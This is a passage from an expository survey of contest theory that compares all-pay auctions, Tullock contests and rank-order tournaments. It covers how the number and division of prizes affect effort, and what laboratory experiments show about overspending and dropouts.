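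For example, suppose 30 per cent of applicants win, each values a grant at 100 hours, and aiming for e points takes e²/100 hours, so that aiming for 50 points takes 25 hours. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 points, everybody aims for 35 points, which takes 12 hours, and the threshold for winning is 61 points. Facing the same threshold, an applicant who valued a grant at 50 hours would aim for 12 points and have a 17 per cent chance of winning, while one who valued it at 150 hours would aim for 60 points and have a 49 per cent chance. The threshold is now a level of performance, and effort rises smoothly with valuation on both sides of it.

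When luck matters less, this equilibrium no longer exists. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the formula gives 58 points, which takes 34 hours. An applicant would do better to stay out than to spend 34 hours on a 30 per cent chance of a grant worth 100. Azrieli and Chambers conclude from the formula that contestants may use up more than the prizes are worth, but this cannot happen in equilibrium, for the reason Baye and colleagues gave for Tullock's formula.

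The outcome instead resembles the all-pay auction, and the gap in effort that luck had removed returns. Identical applicants split into two groups, and the bar settles at 70 points. About two-thirds aim for 66 points, which takes 43 hours and gives them a 45 per cent chance of a grant. The others aim for 8 points, which takes less than an hour and gives them a 2 per cent chance. Both choices have an average payoff of about 1.3 hours, and any target in between has a lower one.

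The nested Tullock contest is a special case of this model. Measure effort by a = log x, so that the cost is e^a and the marginal cost is x. With extreme-value luck, the condition becomes

x = rV·(1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − p)).

At r = 1, with 30 per cent winning and V = 100, equilibrium effort in a very large contest is 25 hours, compared with 23.5 for ten applicants and three grants. The chance of winning is 1 − exp(−λ·x^r), where λ is set so that the number of winners equals the number of prizes. An applicant who works twice as long as everybody else has a 51 per cent chance, and one who works ten times as long has a 97 per cent chance. Azrieli and Chambers object to other recent extensions of Tullock's formula to very large contests because they can give "probabilities" above 1. For instance, if the chance were 30 per cent times effort relative to the average, somebody who worked ten times as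 long as average would win with a probability of 3.

### Lazear and Rosen's tournaments

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed a closely related model in 1981 to explain why firms pay workers by rank. In their model, an employer sees only each worker's output, which is effort plus luck, and gives the better-paid job to the worker with the highest output.

In a small contest, the bar is the output of the critical rival, which depends partly on luck. The condition for effort is therefore the same as in a large contest, except that the density of luck at the bar is averaged over the bar's possible positions. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 points, ten applicants for three grants aim for 32 points, instead of 35 in a large contest.

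Lazear and Rosen's model adds luck to effort, while Tullock's multiplies effort by luck. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the Tullock contest is a Lazear–Rosen tournament in which contestants choose a, the logarithm of effort, at cost e^a. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest “additive”?*, determine exactly which contests can be rewritten this way. A contest is a Lazear–Rosen tournament in different units exactly when the amount of luck that an extra unit of effort can replace, with performance unchanged, is a function of effort times a function of luck. The result also holds when contestants differ from one another or are risk-averse.

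Economists who model tournaments usually assume that effort costs are convex and that luck matters enough for a pure-strategy equilibrium to exist. They mostly ask how an employer should set pay, whereas economists who study rent seeking ask how much effort is wasted.

### The two literatures side by side

| | All-pay auction | Tullock contest |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the winner | Effort alone | Effort and luck, in a mix set by r |
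| Form of equilibrium | Random effort if valuations are known, a smooth curve if they are private, close to a threshold if there are many contestants and prizes | One fixed effort for each contestant if r is moderate, random effort if r is high |
| Role of private information | Makes deliberate randomising unnecessary and usually leads to a formula | Not needed for an equilibrium in fixed efforts, and usually rules out a formula |
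| Who drops out | Everyone ranked below the marginal contestant if valuations are known and costs are ordered; nobody with a positive valuation if valuations are private and come from one distribution | Contestants who value the prize much less than rivals who are certain to work; at high r, even some identical contestants |
| Rent dissipation | Complete on average if valuations are equal and known, otherwise usually partial | Partial if r is moderate; with one prize and high r, the same as in the all-pay auction in the cases proved so far |
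| Typical questions | Who takes part, and how do information, caps and head starts change effort? | How much do rivals waste, and how does this depend on luck and on the number of rivals? |

The all-pay auction suits contests with a precise measure of performance, such as a machine-marked exam, or lobbying where the politician favours the highest spender. Tullock's rule suits searches for a good idea and races for a discovery. A tournament with additive luck suits promotions based on measured output, where a good month adds about as much to a weak worker's sales as to a strong one's. Grant panels also make errors, so a model without luck exaggerates how much a small lead is worth to an applicant.

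The choice of model can reverse the advice to an organiser. Suppose three contestants value one prize at 100, 50 and 50 hours. In the all-pay auction, total effort averages at most 37.5 hours, and excluding the strongest contestant raises it to 50. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, total effort is 40 hours, and the same exclusion lowers it to 25. In the all-pay auction, the strongest contestant discourages the other two so much that they compete harder when that contestant is excluded.

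Critics of Tullock's rule object that its formula came before any account of how the panel decides. Fu and Lu describe the series of lotteries in the nested contest as a "black box". In *Unifying Contests* (2007), they also point out that lotteries held one after another fit badly with contestants who choose their effort once. Their ranking model answers both objections. Ewerhart adds that economists often keep r low only because this makes the equilibrium easy to find.

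Versions of the rule that favour some contestants are harder to defend. Raising one applicant's noisy score by a fixed percentage multiplies that applicant's tickets by a constant, which fits the ranking model. Free tickets, however, correspond to output that exists before any work, and a panel that sees only the final score cannot add that afterwards. *Microfounded Contest Design* (Kirkegaard, 2020) argues that work on biased contests has strayed from the foundations of the original rule. Yu responds by deriving free tickets from general principles. One is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must not change the relative influence that contestants' efforts have on each other's chances.

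Critics of the all-pay auction object that no real panel can detect a lead of one minute. The payoff results are a partial defence, since a good deal of luck leaves average payoffs unchanged when there is one prize. But they do not extend to contests with still more luck, and they assume that contestants know each other's valuations. This assumption can matter even without luck. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that it is needed for the familiar result that total effort falls when one of two equal contestants becomes stronger.

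Private information and luck are hard to combine in either model. Kirkegaard's mixture model, introduced in the paper on financial constraints, combines them by drawing each contestant's performance from either a good or a bad distribution, with effort raising the chance of the good one. However many private characteristics a rival has, a contestant needs to know only that rival's average chance of drawing from the good distribution. Effort then responds smoothly to valuation. The mixture model also has different implications for exclusion. If an organiser with three contestants gains by excluding one, it should exclude the weakest, because the two stronger contestants then work harder and have no reason to react to each other.

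## How effort changes with the number of winners and contestants

An organiser can change total effort by excluding a contestant or by changing the number of winners. A funder with three grants, for example, might add a fourth of the same size or split the same money into four smaller grants. Adding a grant of the same size raises total effort as long as winners are scarce, but splitting the same money into more grants usually lowers it.

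### Adding prizes of the same value

Let valuations be private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 hours. By revenue equivalence, total effort is the number of prizes times the expected (k+1)-th highest valuation, which in hundreds of hours gives

total effort = k(n − k)/(n + 1).

An extra grant adds a winner but lowers the valuation that a contestant has to beat. With ten applicants, total effort is highest when half of them win. It rises from 82 hours for one grant to 191 for three and 227 for five, then falls to 191 for seven and 82 for nine.

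With three applicants, total effort averages 50 hours whether there is one grant or two. The method from the section on private valuations gives b(v) = (2/3)v³ for one grant and v² − (2/3)v³ for two. Applicants with valuations below 75 hours therefore work more when there are two grants, and those with valuations above 75 hours work more when there is one.

| Valuation | One grant | Two grants of the same size | Two grants of half the size |
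|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 75 | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 17 |
| Average total effort | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Applicants with valuations below 75 hours work harder when there are two grants than when there is one, because they have a realistic chance of second place. Those above 75 hours work less, because they have to beat only the weaker of their two rivals.

The share of winners p that maximizes total effort depends on the distribution of valuations. In a very large contest, average effort per contestant is p·v*, where the threshold valuation v* falls as p rises. Total effort is highest when a third of contestants win if most valuations are low, with F(v) = √v, and when two-thirds win if most are high, with F(v) = v².

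Luck can also change the share of winners that maximizes effort. In a very large nested Tullock contest between identical contestants, effort is proportional to (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − p)), where p is the share who win, and is highest when 63 per cent win. If luck is normally distributed and added to effort, effort is highest when half win, because the threshold for winning is then where narrow misses are most common.

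When identical contestants know each other's valuations and luck plays no part, total effort averages kV, where k is the number of prizes and V is the value of each. Each extra prize therefore raises total effort until there is a prize for everyone, when effort falls to zero. Ten applicants who each value a grant at 100 hours work an average of 900 hours in total for nine grants and none for ten. If three applicants value a grant at 10, 8 and 5 days, their total effort averages 7.2 days for one grant, 8.6 for two and zero for three.

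### Adding contestants

When the number of prizes is fixed and valuations are private, adding contestants raises total effort but lowers average effort. With three grants, going from ten applicants to twenty raises total effort from 191 hours to 243 and lowers the average from 19 hours to 12. Total effort approaches 300 hours as the number of applicants grows.

A new rival makes strong applicants work more and weak applicants work less. When a fourth applicant joins three who are competing for two grants, the dividing line is a valuation of 54 hours. An applicant who values a grant at 100 hours goes from 33 hours of work to 50, because the second-strongest rival is now likely to be closer behind. An applicant who values it at 25 hours is now less likely to win a grant and so works less.

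### Dividing a fixed sum

Now suppose that the funder has a fixed sum and divides it equally among k winners, and that half the money is worth half as much to everyone. Each prize is then worth v/k, and total effort falls to

(n − k)/(n + 1).

With ten applicants, one grant produces 82 hours of work in total, three smaller grants produce 64, and nine very small ones produce 9. For any distribution of valuations, total effort with k winners is the expected (k+1)-th highest valuation, which falls as k rises. If effort has a constant marginal cost, a single prize therefore produces more total effort than any division into equal prizes.

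Moldovanu and Sela proved that a single prize is also better than unequal prizes. With a first prize V₁ and a second prize V₂, equilibrium effort is

b(v) = A(v)·V₁ + B(v)·V₂,

so A and B measure how strongly each prize motivates a contestant with valuation v. For three contestants with uniform valuations, A(v) is (2/3)v³ and B(v) is v² − (4/3)v³. A rises with valuation throughout. B is positive for contestants with valuations below 0.75 and negative above, since a good second prize makes losing the first less painful. A averages 1/6 and B averages zero, so moving money from the first prize to the second lowers total effort. Moldovanu and Sela show that A has the higher average for every distribution of ability. The result also holds if each extra point of quality is easier to produce than the last.

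Prizes for lower ranks can reduce effort even when they cost the organiser nothing. In the contest with ten applicants, a fifth prize of the same size raises total effort by 9 hours, and a sixth lowers it by 9. Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, finds that prizes between the first and the last encourage contestants of low ability and discourage those of high ability. Each such prize raises average effort if the density of contestants rises with their cost of effort, and lowers it if the density falls. Goel applies this to grades that are valued for what they reveal about a student's ability. The scheme that maximises effort always gives the best student a unique grade, but it may put many of the others in the same grade.

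When effort has a constant cost, the case for a single prize depends on private information. If contestants are identical and know it, every way of dividing the money among fewer than n winners produces the same total effort. Baranski and Goel prove that a single prize is strictly best when contestants privately draw their abilities from the same distribution with at least two possible values.

Splitting the prize can increase total effort if everyone knows that one contestant is much stronger. Suppose three applicants value the whole sum at 100, 10 and 10 hours. With a single prize, total effort is at most 5.5 hours, because the strong applicant discourages the others. With two half-sized prizes, total effort is 9.9 hours in one equilibrium. The strong applicant nearly always wins one prize, and the other two compete on equal terms for the second. Sisak conjectured in a survey of contest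 theory that several prizes might also be best when abilities are private but take only a few possible values. Baranski and Goel's theorem rules this out when contestants' abilities are drawn from the same distribution, but leaves open the case where the distributions differ.

### When quality gets harder to produce

If each extra point of quality takes more hours than the last, an organiser who wants quality has a reason to spread the work more evenly across applicants. Suppose a proposal of quality x takes 100x² hours. With three applicants and uniform valuations, replacing one prize with two half-sized ones halves total work, from 50 hours to 25, but lowers total quality by only 20 per cent. Quality falls less than work because applicants with low valuations now work more, and each applicant's first hours produce the most quality.

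Moldovanu and Sela's condition measures this effect. Let g(h) be the quality that h hours produce, and let the sum be one unit of money. Taking a little from a single first prize to create a second raises total quality exactly when the average of

(B(v) − A(v))·g′(A(v))

is positive. The first factor is the change in hours, and the second is the quality that one more hour would add. Because g′ is larger for those who work little, the condition gives extra weight to the contestants whom a second prize encourages.

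In one example, three contestants have quadratic costs, and the least able needs at most twice as many hours as the most able to produce the same quality. The best division of the prize money gives about 63 per cent to the winner and 37 per cent to the runner-up. A second prize still helps in this example even when an entry fee excludes weak contestants.

A single prize is best for three contestants who also have quadratic costs but whose valuations are spread between 0 and 100 hours. These contestants differ from each other far more than those in Moldovanu and Sela's example. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, shows that a wider spread of uniformly distributed valuations favours a single prize when costs are quadratic.

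Zhang also found the exact condition under which a single prize beats every other division. Let m(v) be the marginal cost of quality for a contestant with valuation v in the contest with one prize. The condition is that

J(v) = v/m(v) − (1/f(v)) · ∫ f(z)/m(z) dz, with z running from v to the highest valuation,

never falls as v rises. The first term is the quality gained by giving contestants near v a slightly larger prize on average. The second is the quality lost because everyone above them can now relax a little. If J rises with v, the organiser should move prize money towards the strongest contestants until all of it goes to the winner.

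With uniform valuations and quadratic costs, the condition for a single prize to be best holds for up to four contestants. With five, the best division gives 4/5 to the winner and 1/5 to the runner-up. With six, the shares are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. For ten contestants, Zhang's formula gives about 40, 27, 17, 10, 5, 2 and 0.5 per cent to the top seven. Compared with a single prize, this division lowers total work from 82 hours to 60 but raises total quality by about 15 per cent.

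If cost rises less steeply, as quality to the power 5/4, a single prize remains best for up to eight contestants. But if the marginal cost of quality is close to zero at the lowest quality levels, then for any distribution of valuations, a single prize is no longer best once there are enough contestants.

Zhang finds that adding contestants always raises total quality under convex costs if the organiser adjusts the prizes. In the example, total work stays at 60 hours for any number of contestants from four upwards, but more people share it, so each hour produces more. The finding assumes that the organiser cannot tell who is strong before the work begins. An organiser who can may gain by limiting entry to the strongest applicants.

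### Prizes in very large contests

The division of prize money is easier to analyse when there are many contestants. Raising the prize at one rank makes contestants near that rank compete harder, until their extra effort offsets the whole increase. Everyone above them can make less effort, because a slightly lower rank now pays better. Olszewski and Siegel use this to find the best prizes even when contestants differ in publicly known ways.

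If costs are linear or concave and money has a constant value to contestants, one grand prize is best. If costs are convex, it is better to have many prizes that decline gradually with rank, and nearly everyone should get something when the marginal cost of quality starts near zero. In Zhang's example with quadratic costs, the top prize approaches four times the average prize per contestant, and a contestant in the middle of the ranking gets half the average. Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, also recommend graded prizes when contestants value each extra pound less than the last, and suggest that many real contests have too few prizes and that these are too similar.

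Equal prizes are best when the size of each prize is capped, as it is for several categories of US National Science Foundation grant. With linear costs, the organiser should give several prizes of the maximum size and may leave some money unspent. If valuations are uniformly distributed, the organiser should leave any remaining money unspent once half of the contestants win.

An organiser who cares only about the few best performances should offer a few prizes, each as large as possible, whatever the shape of costs. Olszewski and Siegel see this pattern in crowdsourcing contests, which attract many entrants and reward few.

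### Identical contestants who know each other

With convex costs, the case for sharing the prize is stronger when contestants have no private information. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) found in *Turning Up the Heat* that making prizes more unequal always lowers effort when contestants are identical and have known, convex costs. Effort is highest when everyone except the worst performer receives an equal prize.

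Identical contestants compete away the whole value of the prizes, so each bears the same average cost however that total is divided. More unequal prizes make their random efforts more spread out. When each further increase in quality is harder to produce than the last, uneven effort yields less quality on average than steady effort with the same cost, so more unequal prizes lower average quality.

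For example, three contestants who each value the whole sum at 100 hours of work will work 33 hours each on average, whether the sum is awarded as one prize or split equally into two. Their efforts range from 0 to 100 hours with one prize and from 0 to 50 with two. If costs are quadratic, the narrower range raises average quality by 11 per cent. Private valuations reversed this comparison, because contestants kept more of a shared prize and total work fell by half.

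Fang and colleagues also find that merging contests lowers effort. Suppose two divisions of a firm each have three workers and one promotion. If all six workers instead compete for both promotions, average hours stay the same, but average quality falls by 7 per cent under quadratic costs. Adding contestants without adding prizes also lowers effort per contestant. When a fourth contestant joins three competing for one prize, average quality falls by 20 per cent, although total quality rises by 7 per cent.

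These results depend on contestants having no better way to gamble than varying their effort. In Kim and colleagues' model, contestants can choose risky projects instead. If costs are strictly convex, effort then depends only on the prize money per contestant, so how the money is divided makes no difference. If costs are convex over one range and concave over another, Kim and colleagues find that a single prize maximises effort.

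### Luck with heavy tails

When luck is added to effort, the best number of prizes depends on how common extreme luck is. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies identical contestants with convex costs and enough luck that everyone chooses the same effort. Luck alone then determines the ranking, and extra effort changes a contestant's rank only when a rival is close.

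Suppose the organiser divides a sum W equally among k winners. In the tournament model of the previous section, the marginal cost of effort equals the value of a prize, W/k, times the average density of luck at the critical rival's position. Rearranging this gives

c′(e) = (W/n) × the average failure rate of luck at the (k+1)-th highest of n draws.

The failure rate at t is ℓ(t)/(1 − L(t)), the density of luck at t divided by the chance of having more luck than t. If the failure rate rises with t, as it does for the normal distribution, the average is highest for k = 1 and a single prize is best. If it falls, it is best to reward everyone except the last. If it is constant, how the prize money is divided makes no difference.

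Suppose ten contestants compete for prizes worth 100 hours in total, aiming for e points takes e²/100 hours, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 points. Each contestant aims for 15 points if there is one prize, 11 if there are three equal prizes, and fewer than two if there are nine. If luck instead follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t², nine equal prizes bring 2.3 times as much effort as one, provided that luck matters enough for the equilibrium to exist. This is because the best results are then so far apart that a little more work rarely changes who comes first, while the lower ranks are close together.

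The failure rate also determines how adding contestants changes total effort. With one prize and quadratic costs, total effort is proportional to the average failure rate at the second-highest draw. Total effort therefore rises with the number of contestants when luck is normally distributed. When luck follows the same power law, going from ten contestants to twenty lowers total effort by 28 per cent.

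Drugov and Ryvkin cite book sales and film ratings as examples of power laws, and argue that sharing prizes in such fields can strengthen incentives and reduce inequality. In the Tullock contest, luck has a rising failure rate, which fits Schweinzer and Segev's advice to offer one prize. With at most four contestants, a single prize is best for any symmetric distribution of luck.

### Contests that need entrants

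All of these comparisons take the set of contestants as given. In *Competition amongst Contests*, Azmat and Möller model two contests that compete for the same identical, risk-neutral contestants with constant costs. Organisers who want the most entrants offer several prizes when luck plays no part. Entrants can expect a profit only if few others enter, and the lower prizes then let them win something with little effort. As luck becomes more important, the winner's share of the prize money rises, until one winner gets all of it when luck decides everything. Organisers who want the most total effort always offer a single prize, because the stronger incentive outweighs the loss of entrants.

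Azmat and Möller tested the link between luck and prizes using data on professional road races. Past performance predicted the winner in 43 per cent of 5-kilometre races but in 20 per cent of marathons. The ratio of first to second prize rose with distance, in line with the model.

### Who works hardest when contestants are unequal

In a symmetric contest with private valuations, effort rises with valuation for any number of equal prizes. This can change if strength adds directly to performance, as experience may for a grant applicant. A strong contestant can then work harder to use the advantage, or work less because of it.

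Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, study contests with at least three contestants, where performance is effort plus a random term that tends to be larger for stronger contestants. Stronger contestants work harder when there is a single prize, and weaker contestants work harder when everyone but the last gets the same prize. With an intermediate number of equal prizes, contestants of medium strength may work hardest.

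The large contest with a performance bar shows why. Suppose a grant is worth 100 hours to everyone, the bar is 61 points, and costs and luck are the same as in the example with normal luck. The panel's score now includes a known advantage or disadvantage in points for each applicant.

| Advantage in points | Points from effort | Hours of work | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.2 | 2% |
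| 0 | 35 | 12 | 30% |
| 21 | 40 | 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 88% |

Contestants with an even chance of winning work hardest, because a little extra quality is most likely to change their result. The weakest would need exceptional luck to win, and the strongest would need exceptionally bad luck to lose. With a single prize, the threshold for winning is so high that nearly everyone is below it, and the strongest contestants work hardest because they are closest to it. When all but one contestant wins, the threshold is low, and the weakest work hardest because they are closest.

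An organiser can therefore choose whose effort to encourage by setting the number of prizes. Giebe and Gürtler point out that the organiser of a research competition may need only one excellent project, while a firm whose workers handle sensitive data may care most about the effort of its weakest staff.

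## What people do in laboratory contests

All these results assume that contestants choose their equilibrium effort. This is hard to check outside the laboratory, because researchers rarely know what a prize is worth to people. In a laboratory contest, the experimenter decides how much a prize is worth to each participant and gives everyone money to spend on winning it, and the amount a participant spends is their effort.

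*Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) surveys these experiments. In Tullock contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two contestants, participants usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts, and their efforts vary more. They overspend less consistently in two-person all-pay auctions and in tournaments that add luck to effort.

### Private valuations

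Barut, Kovenock and Noussair (1999), in *A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information*, ran all-pay auctions among six contestants with private valuations. Three sessions offered two prizes and three offered four. Equilibrium total spending is the same in both cases. For uniform valuations, for example, it is k(n − k)/(n + 1) = 8/7 of the highest possible valuation. Participants spent more than the equilibrium amount, and more with two prizes than with four.

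In a published study of 23 sessions, Barut and colleagues (2002) compared the all-pay auction with an auction in which only the winners pay. Total payments were about equal in the two auctions and exceeded the equilibrium level in both, but the winner-pay auction was more likely to give the prizes to the people who valued them most.

With a single prize, Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, also found total effort above both the equilibrium and what bidders paid in a comparable winner-pay auction. Participants moved closer to the equilibrium with experience. According to *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, the participants who tended to overspend were those with high valuations.

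### Dropouts and workaholics

Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, tested the theory of how to divide prize money. Four participants, each with a private cost of effort, competed for one or two prizes over 50 rounds. Average effort was consistent with the theory, but only because individual errors offset each other. Equilibrium effort rises continuously with ability, whereas participants with low ability made little or no effort and those with high ability worked harder than predicted.

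The pattern resembles the threshold strategy of a very large contest, but it must have a different cause. With four contestants, the chance of winning rises gradually with valuation instead of jumping at a cutoff. If two of the four win and valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 hours, equilibrium effort rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum as valuation increases from 32 to 86 hours.

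Hörisch and Kirchkamp (*Less fighting than expected*, 2008) found the same pattern with only two contestants. The prize was worth 100 points, and each unit of effort cost a participant between 2.2 and 4.4 points, which the rival did not know. In equilibrium, effort rises smoothly from zero at the highest cost to 31.5 units at the lowest. Participants with high costs exerted less effort than this, and those with low costs exerted more. With only one rival, there is no averaging across rivals, so the large-contest argument cannot explain the jump.

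Hörisch and Kirchkamp found underspending and no jump in a war of attrition, where the winner pays only as much as the loser spent. In equilibrium, a contestant with a given cost has the same chance of winning there as in an all-pay contest, so the chance of winning cannot by itself explain the jump.

### Can loss aversion explain the pattern?

Müller and Schotter's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Whether this explanation works depends on what contestants count as a loss.

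Suppose first that a loss means ending the contest with less than they would have had by doing nothing, and that it counts λ times as much as a gain. A loser's payoff is then −λe instead of −e. If b₀(v) is the equilibrium effort without loss aversion, the copying argument for private valuations gives

b(v) = b₀(v) / [H(v) + λ·(1 − H(v))].

Contestants with little chance of winning reduce their effort by a factor of almost λ, while a contestant who is certain to win does not change theirs. This explains the dropouts but not the workaholics, since no one increases their effort.

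Now suppose that contestants measure the outcome against their expectations. Somebody who expected to win is disappointed to lose, and somebody who expected to lose is pleasantly surprised to win, but disappointment weighs more. On balance, this uncertainty costs a contestant Λ·v·H·(1 − H), where Λ measures the extra weight of disappointment. The cost is greatest at an even chance of winning. Effort causes no surprise, because everyone pays it whatever happens. The equilibrium condition becomes

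b′(v) = v·H′(v)·(1 − Λ + 2Λ·H(v)).

More effort makes the result less certain for a contestant who will probably lose, and more certain for one who will probably win. Effort therefore rises more slowly than before at low valuations and faster at high ones. The table compares the two versions for three applicants, two grants and uniform valuations, with λ = 2 and Λ = 0.5. All amounts are in hours.

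| Valuation | No loss aversion | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| 75 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| 100 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Average total effort | 50 | 45 | 55 |

The version based on expectations produces both dropouts and workaholics, although effort still rises smoothly. But it does not explain how total effort varies with the number of prizes. For six contestants with uniform valuations and Λ = 0.5, it predicts total effort about 8 per cent below the usual equilibrium with two prizes and 8 per cent above it with four. Barut and colleagues found overspending with both two and four prizes, and more with two.

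Comparisons with winner-pay auctions are also inconclusive. *Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders* (2012) shows that the all-pay auction raises more revenue than a first-price auction if bidders judge the prize and the payment separately, and less if they judge the overall payoff. Noussair and Silver's result fits the first case, but Barut and colleagues found no difference in revenue.

### Known valuations with one prize or two

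Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, compared three all-pay auctions in which everyone knew that all contestants valued a prize equally. The 138 participants, students at a Californian university, each played one version for 40 rounds, against new rivals each time. They started with 2,000 tokens, worth $20, and five randomly chosen rounds determined their winnings and losses.

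The experimenters set the prizes so that average equilibrium effort was always 267 tokens, which uses up the whole value of the prizes.

| | 3 contestants, 1 prize of 800 | 3 contestants, 2 prizes of 400 | 6 contestants, 2 prizes of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 341 | 205 | 354 |
| Total effort as a share of the prizes' value | 128% | 77% | 133% |
| Efforts within 5% of a prize's value | 17% | 5% | 26% |
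| The same in the symmetric equilibrium | 3% | 22% | 7% |
| Average earnings, with $20 expected | $15.88 | $23.36 | $15.11 |

With one prize for every three contestants, participants overspent, whether there was one prize or two. With two prizes for three contestants, they underspent. In that contest, equilibrium efforts bunch near the value of a prize, but few participants went that high. In the other contests, efforts clustered both near zero and near the value of a prize, and the high efforts caused the overspending.

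Most participants varied their effort, as a mixed strategy requires. In the contest with one prize, 72 per cent of them spent less than 40 tokens at least once and more than 760 at least once. In the contest with six contestants, four people spent almost nothing in all 40 rounds. They kept their $20 and earned more than the average participant who competed.

Experience reduced the errors but did not remove them. Allison and colleagues estimated where each session started and the level each version of the contest moved towards. The three sessions with one prize started at 221, 128 and 207 per cent of the prize's value and moved towards 121 per cent. The contests with six contestants moved towards 130 per cent, and those with two prizes for three contestants towards 79 per cent.

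Allison and colleagues conclude that scarce prizes cause overspending, and this also fits Barut and colleagues' result. However, each prize was worth half as much in the three-person contest with two prizes, so prize size may also have affected behaviour.

### Tullock contests

In 1989 Millner and Pratt published the first laboratory study of a Tullock contest, in which two contestants competed for one prize over 20 rounds and overspent. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's overview lists ten Tullock studies published or circulated by 2007. Seven found overspending, two found effort close to equilibrium, and one found underspending.

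Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit 30 Tullock experiments that earlier researchers had pooled. In these data, overspending increases with the number of contestants. It first rises and then falls as participants have more money relative to the prize.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that overspending usually shrinks when participants repeat a one-stage contest, but not when they repeat some contests with several stages, such as a tug-of-war.

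There is less evidence on Tullock contests with several winners. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's overview lists only one such study, by Schmidt, Shupp and Walker, in which four contestants competed once for one or three prizes. It is also the only listed study that found underspending. Participants had no chance to learn from earlier rounds, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave with experience.

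### Explanations for overspending

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth an extra w tokens, contestants should behave as if each prize were worth V + w. To fit Allison and colleagues' data, w would have to be about 220 tokens in the contest with one prize, 260 in the contest with six contestants, and −90 in the contest with two prizes for three contestants, which would mean that people disliked winning. No single value of w can explain all three results. Enjoyment of winning would also raise effort in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's wars of attrition, where participants underspent.

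People may also overspend because they want to do better than their rivals. Suppose a contestant subtracts s times the rivals' average payoff from their own. In a Tullock contest with n contestants, this has the same effect on effort as raising the prize's value by a fraction s/(n − 1). Overspending should then shrink as the number of contestants grows, but in the pooled experiments it increases.

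Errors are a better explanation on this point. A contestant who picks an effort at random between zero and the value of the prize spends half that value on average. That is twice the equilibrium effort in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and two contestants, 2.7 times with four and 5.6 times with ten. In an all-pay auction between two identical contestants, half the value is also the equilibrium average, so random errors would cause no overspending. In Allison and colleagues' three contests, random choices would average 400, 200 and 400 tokens. The actual averages of 341, 205 and 354 lie between these random averages and the equilibrium of 267, so errors can explain underspending as well as overspending.

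Economists model participants' errors in choosing effort with a logit equilibrium, in which people choose efforts with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones. Small errors also barely reduce expected payoffs when rivals randomise as the equilibrium requires, so participants learn little from their results about which effort to choose.

Random errors cannot explain all of these results. They would put 5 per cent of efforts within 5 per cent of the prize's value, rather than the 17 or 26 per cent observed. They also do not explain why Barut and colleagues' participants spent more for two prizes than for four, since a random amount between zero and one's own valuation does not depend on the number of prizes.

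Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that risk aversion in the two-person all-pay auction lowers the effort of weak contestants and raises that of the strongest, as Fibich and colleagues also found. This resembles the observed pattern, but total effort falls, which does not match the experiments. In the war of attrition, risk aversion lowers everyone's effort, which fits the underspending observed there. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* proposes regret as a further cause and tests whether participants change their effort when they get different information about the results.

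### Contests in two stages

*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports an experiment in which two people competed for one prize. Each could spend money in two stages, and the higher total won. Between the stages, participants learned each other's first-stage spending, who was ahead, or only whether each had reached a set amount. The experimenters used two different set amounts, so there were four versions.

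In equilibrium, what participants learn makes no difference to average total spending, which always equals the value of the prize. At least one of the two participants spends nothing in the first stage, but they have to coordinate on who that is. If both spend something, each takes a loss that they cannot recover in the second stage. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and they spend 30 and 10 in the first stage. If both know these amounts, each should add nothing with probability 20 per cent, the size of the lead as a share of the prize. Otherwise, each should bring their total to a random amount between 30 and 110. Both lose 10 on average, and a participant's total may exceed the value of the prize even though nobody makes a mistake in the second stage.

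Participants overspent by similar amounts in all four versions, and Goel and colleagues found no significant effect of the information. Those who spent more in the first stage also spent more in the second, which is consistent with the sunk cost fallacy (spending more because one has already spent a lot). The value of the prize partly limited this effect. A large lead discouraged participants, but less than the equilibrium predicts, and a very small lead did not discourage them.

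Other experiments show that unequal contests discourage contestants, especially the weaker ones. Chowdhury and colleagues report that caps on effort and tie-breaking rules that favour the weaker side can reduce this discouragement.

### From laboratory groups to large contests

Most of these experiments put between two and six people in each contest. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had up to 12, the largest groups in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's overview, and found overspending in ten rounds of an all-pay auction. But they offered only one prize, and a contest with one prize does not produce a threshold no matter how many people enter. Even four prizes would not produce a clear threshold with 12 contestants, because effort still rises gradually with valuation in a contest that small.

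Experiments with small groups cannot show whether people would find the cutoff in a large contest. They also make dropping out look like a worse choice than it would be in a large contest. With three applicants for two grants, somebody who values a grant at 50 hours and drops out forgoes an average gain of 21 hours. In a large contest where 30 per cent win and the cutoff is 70 hours, the same person is right to drop out. A jump in effort in a large contest would not by itself show whether contestants had understood the competition or were averse to losses.

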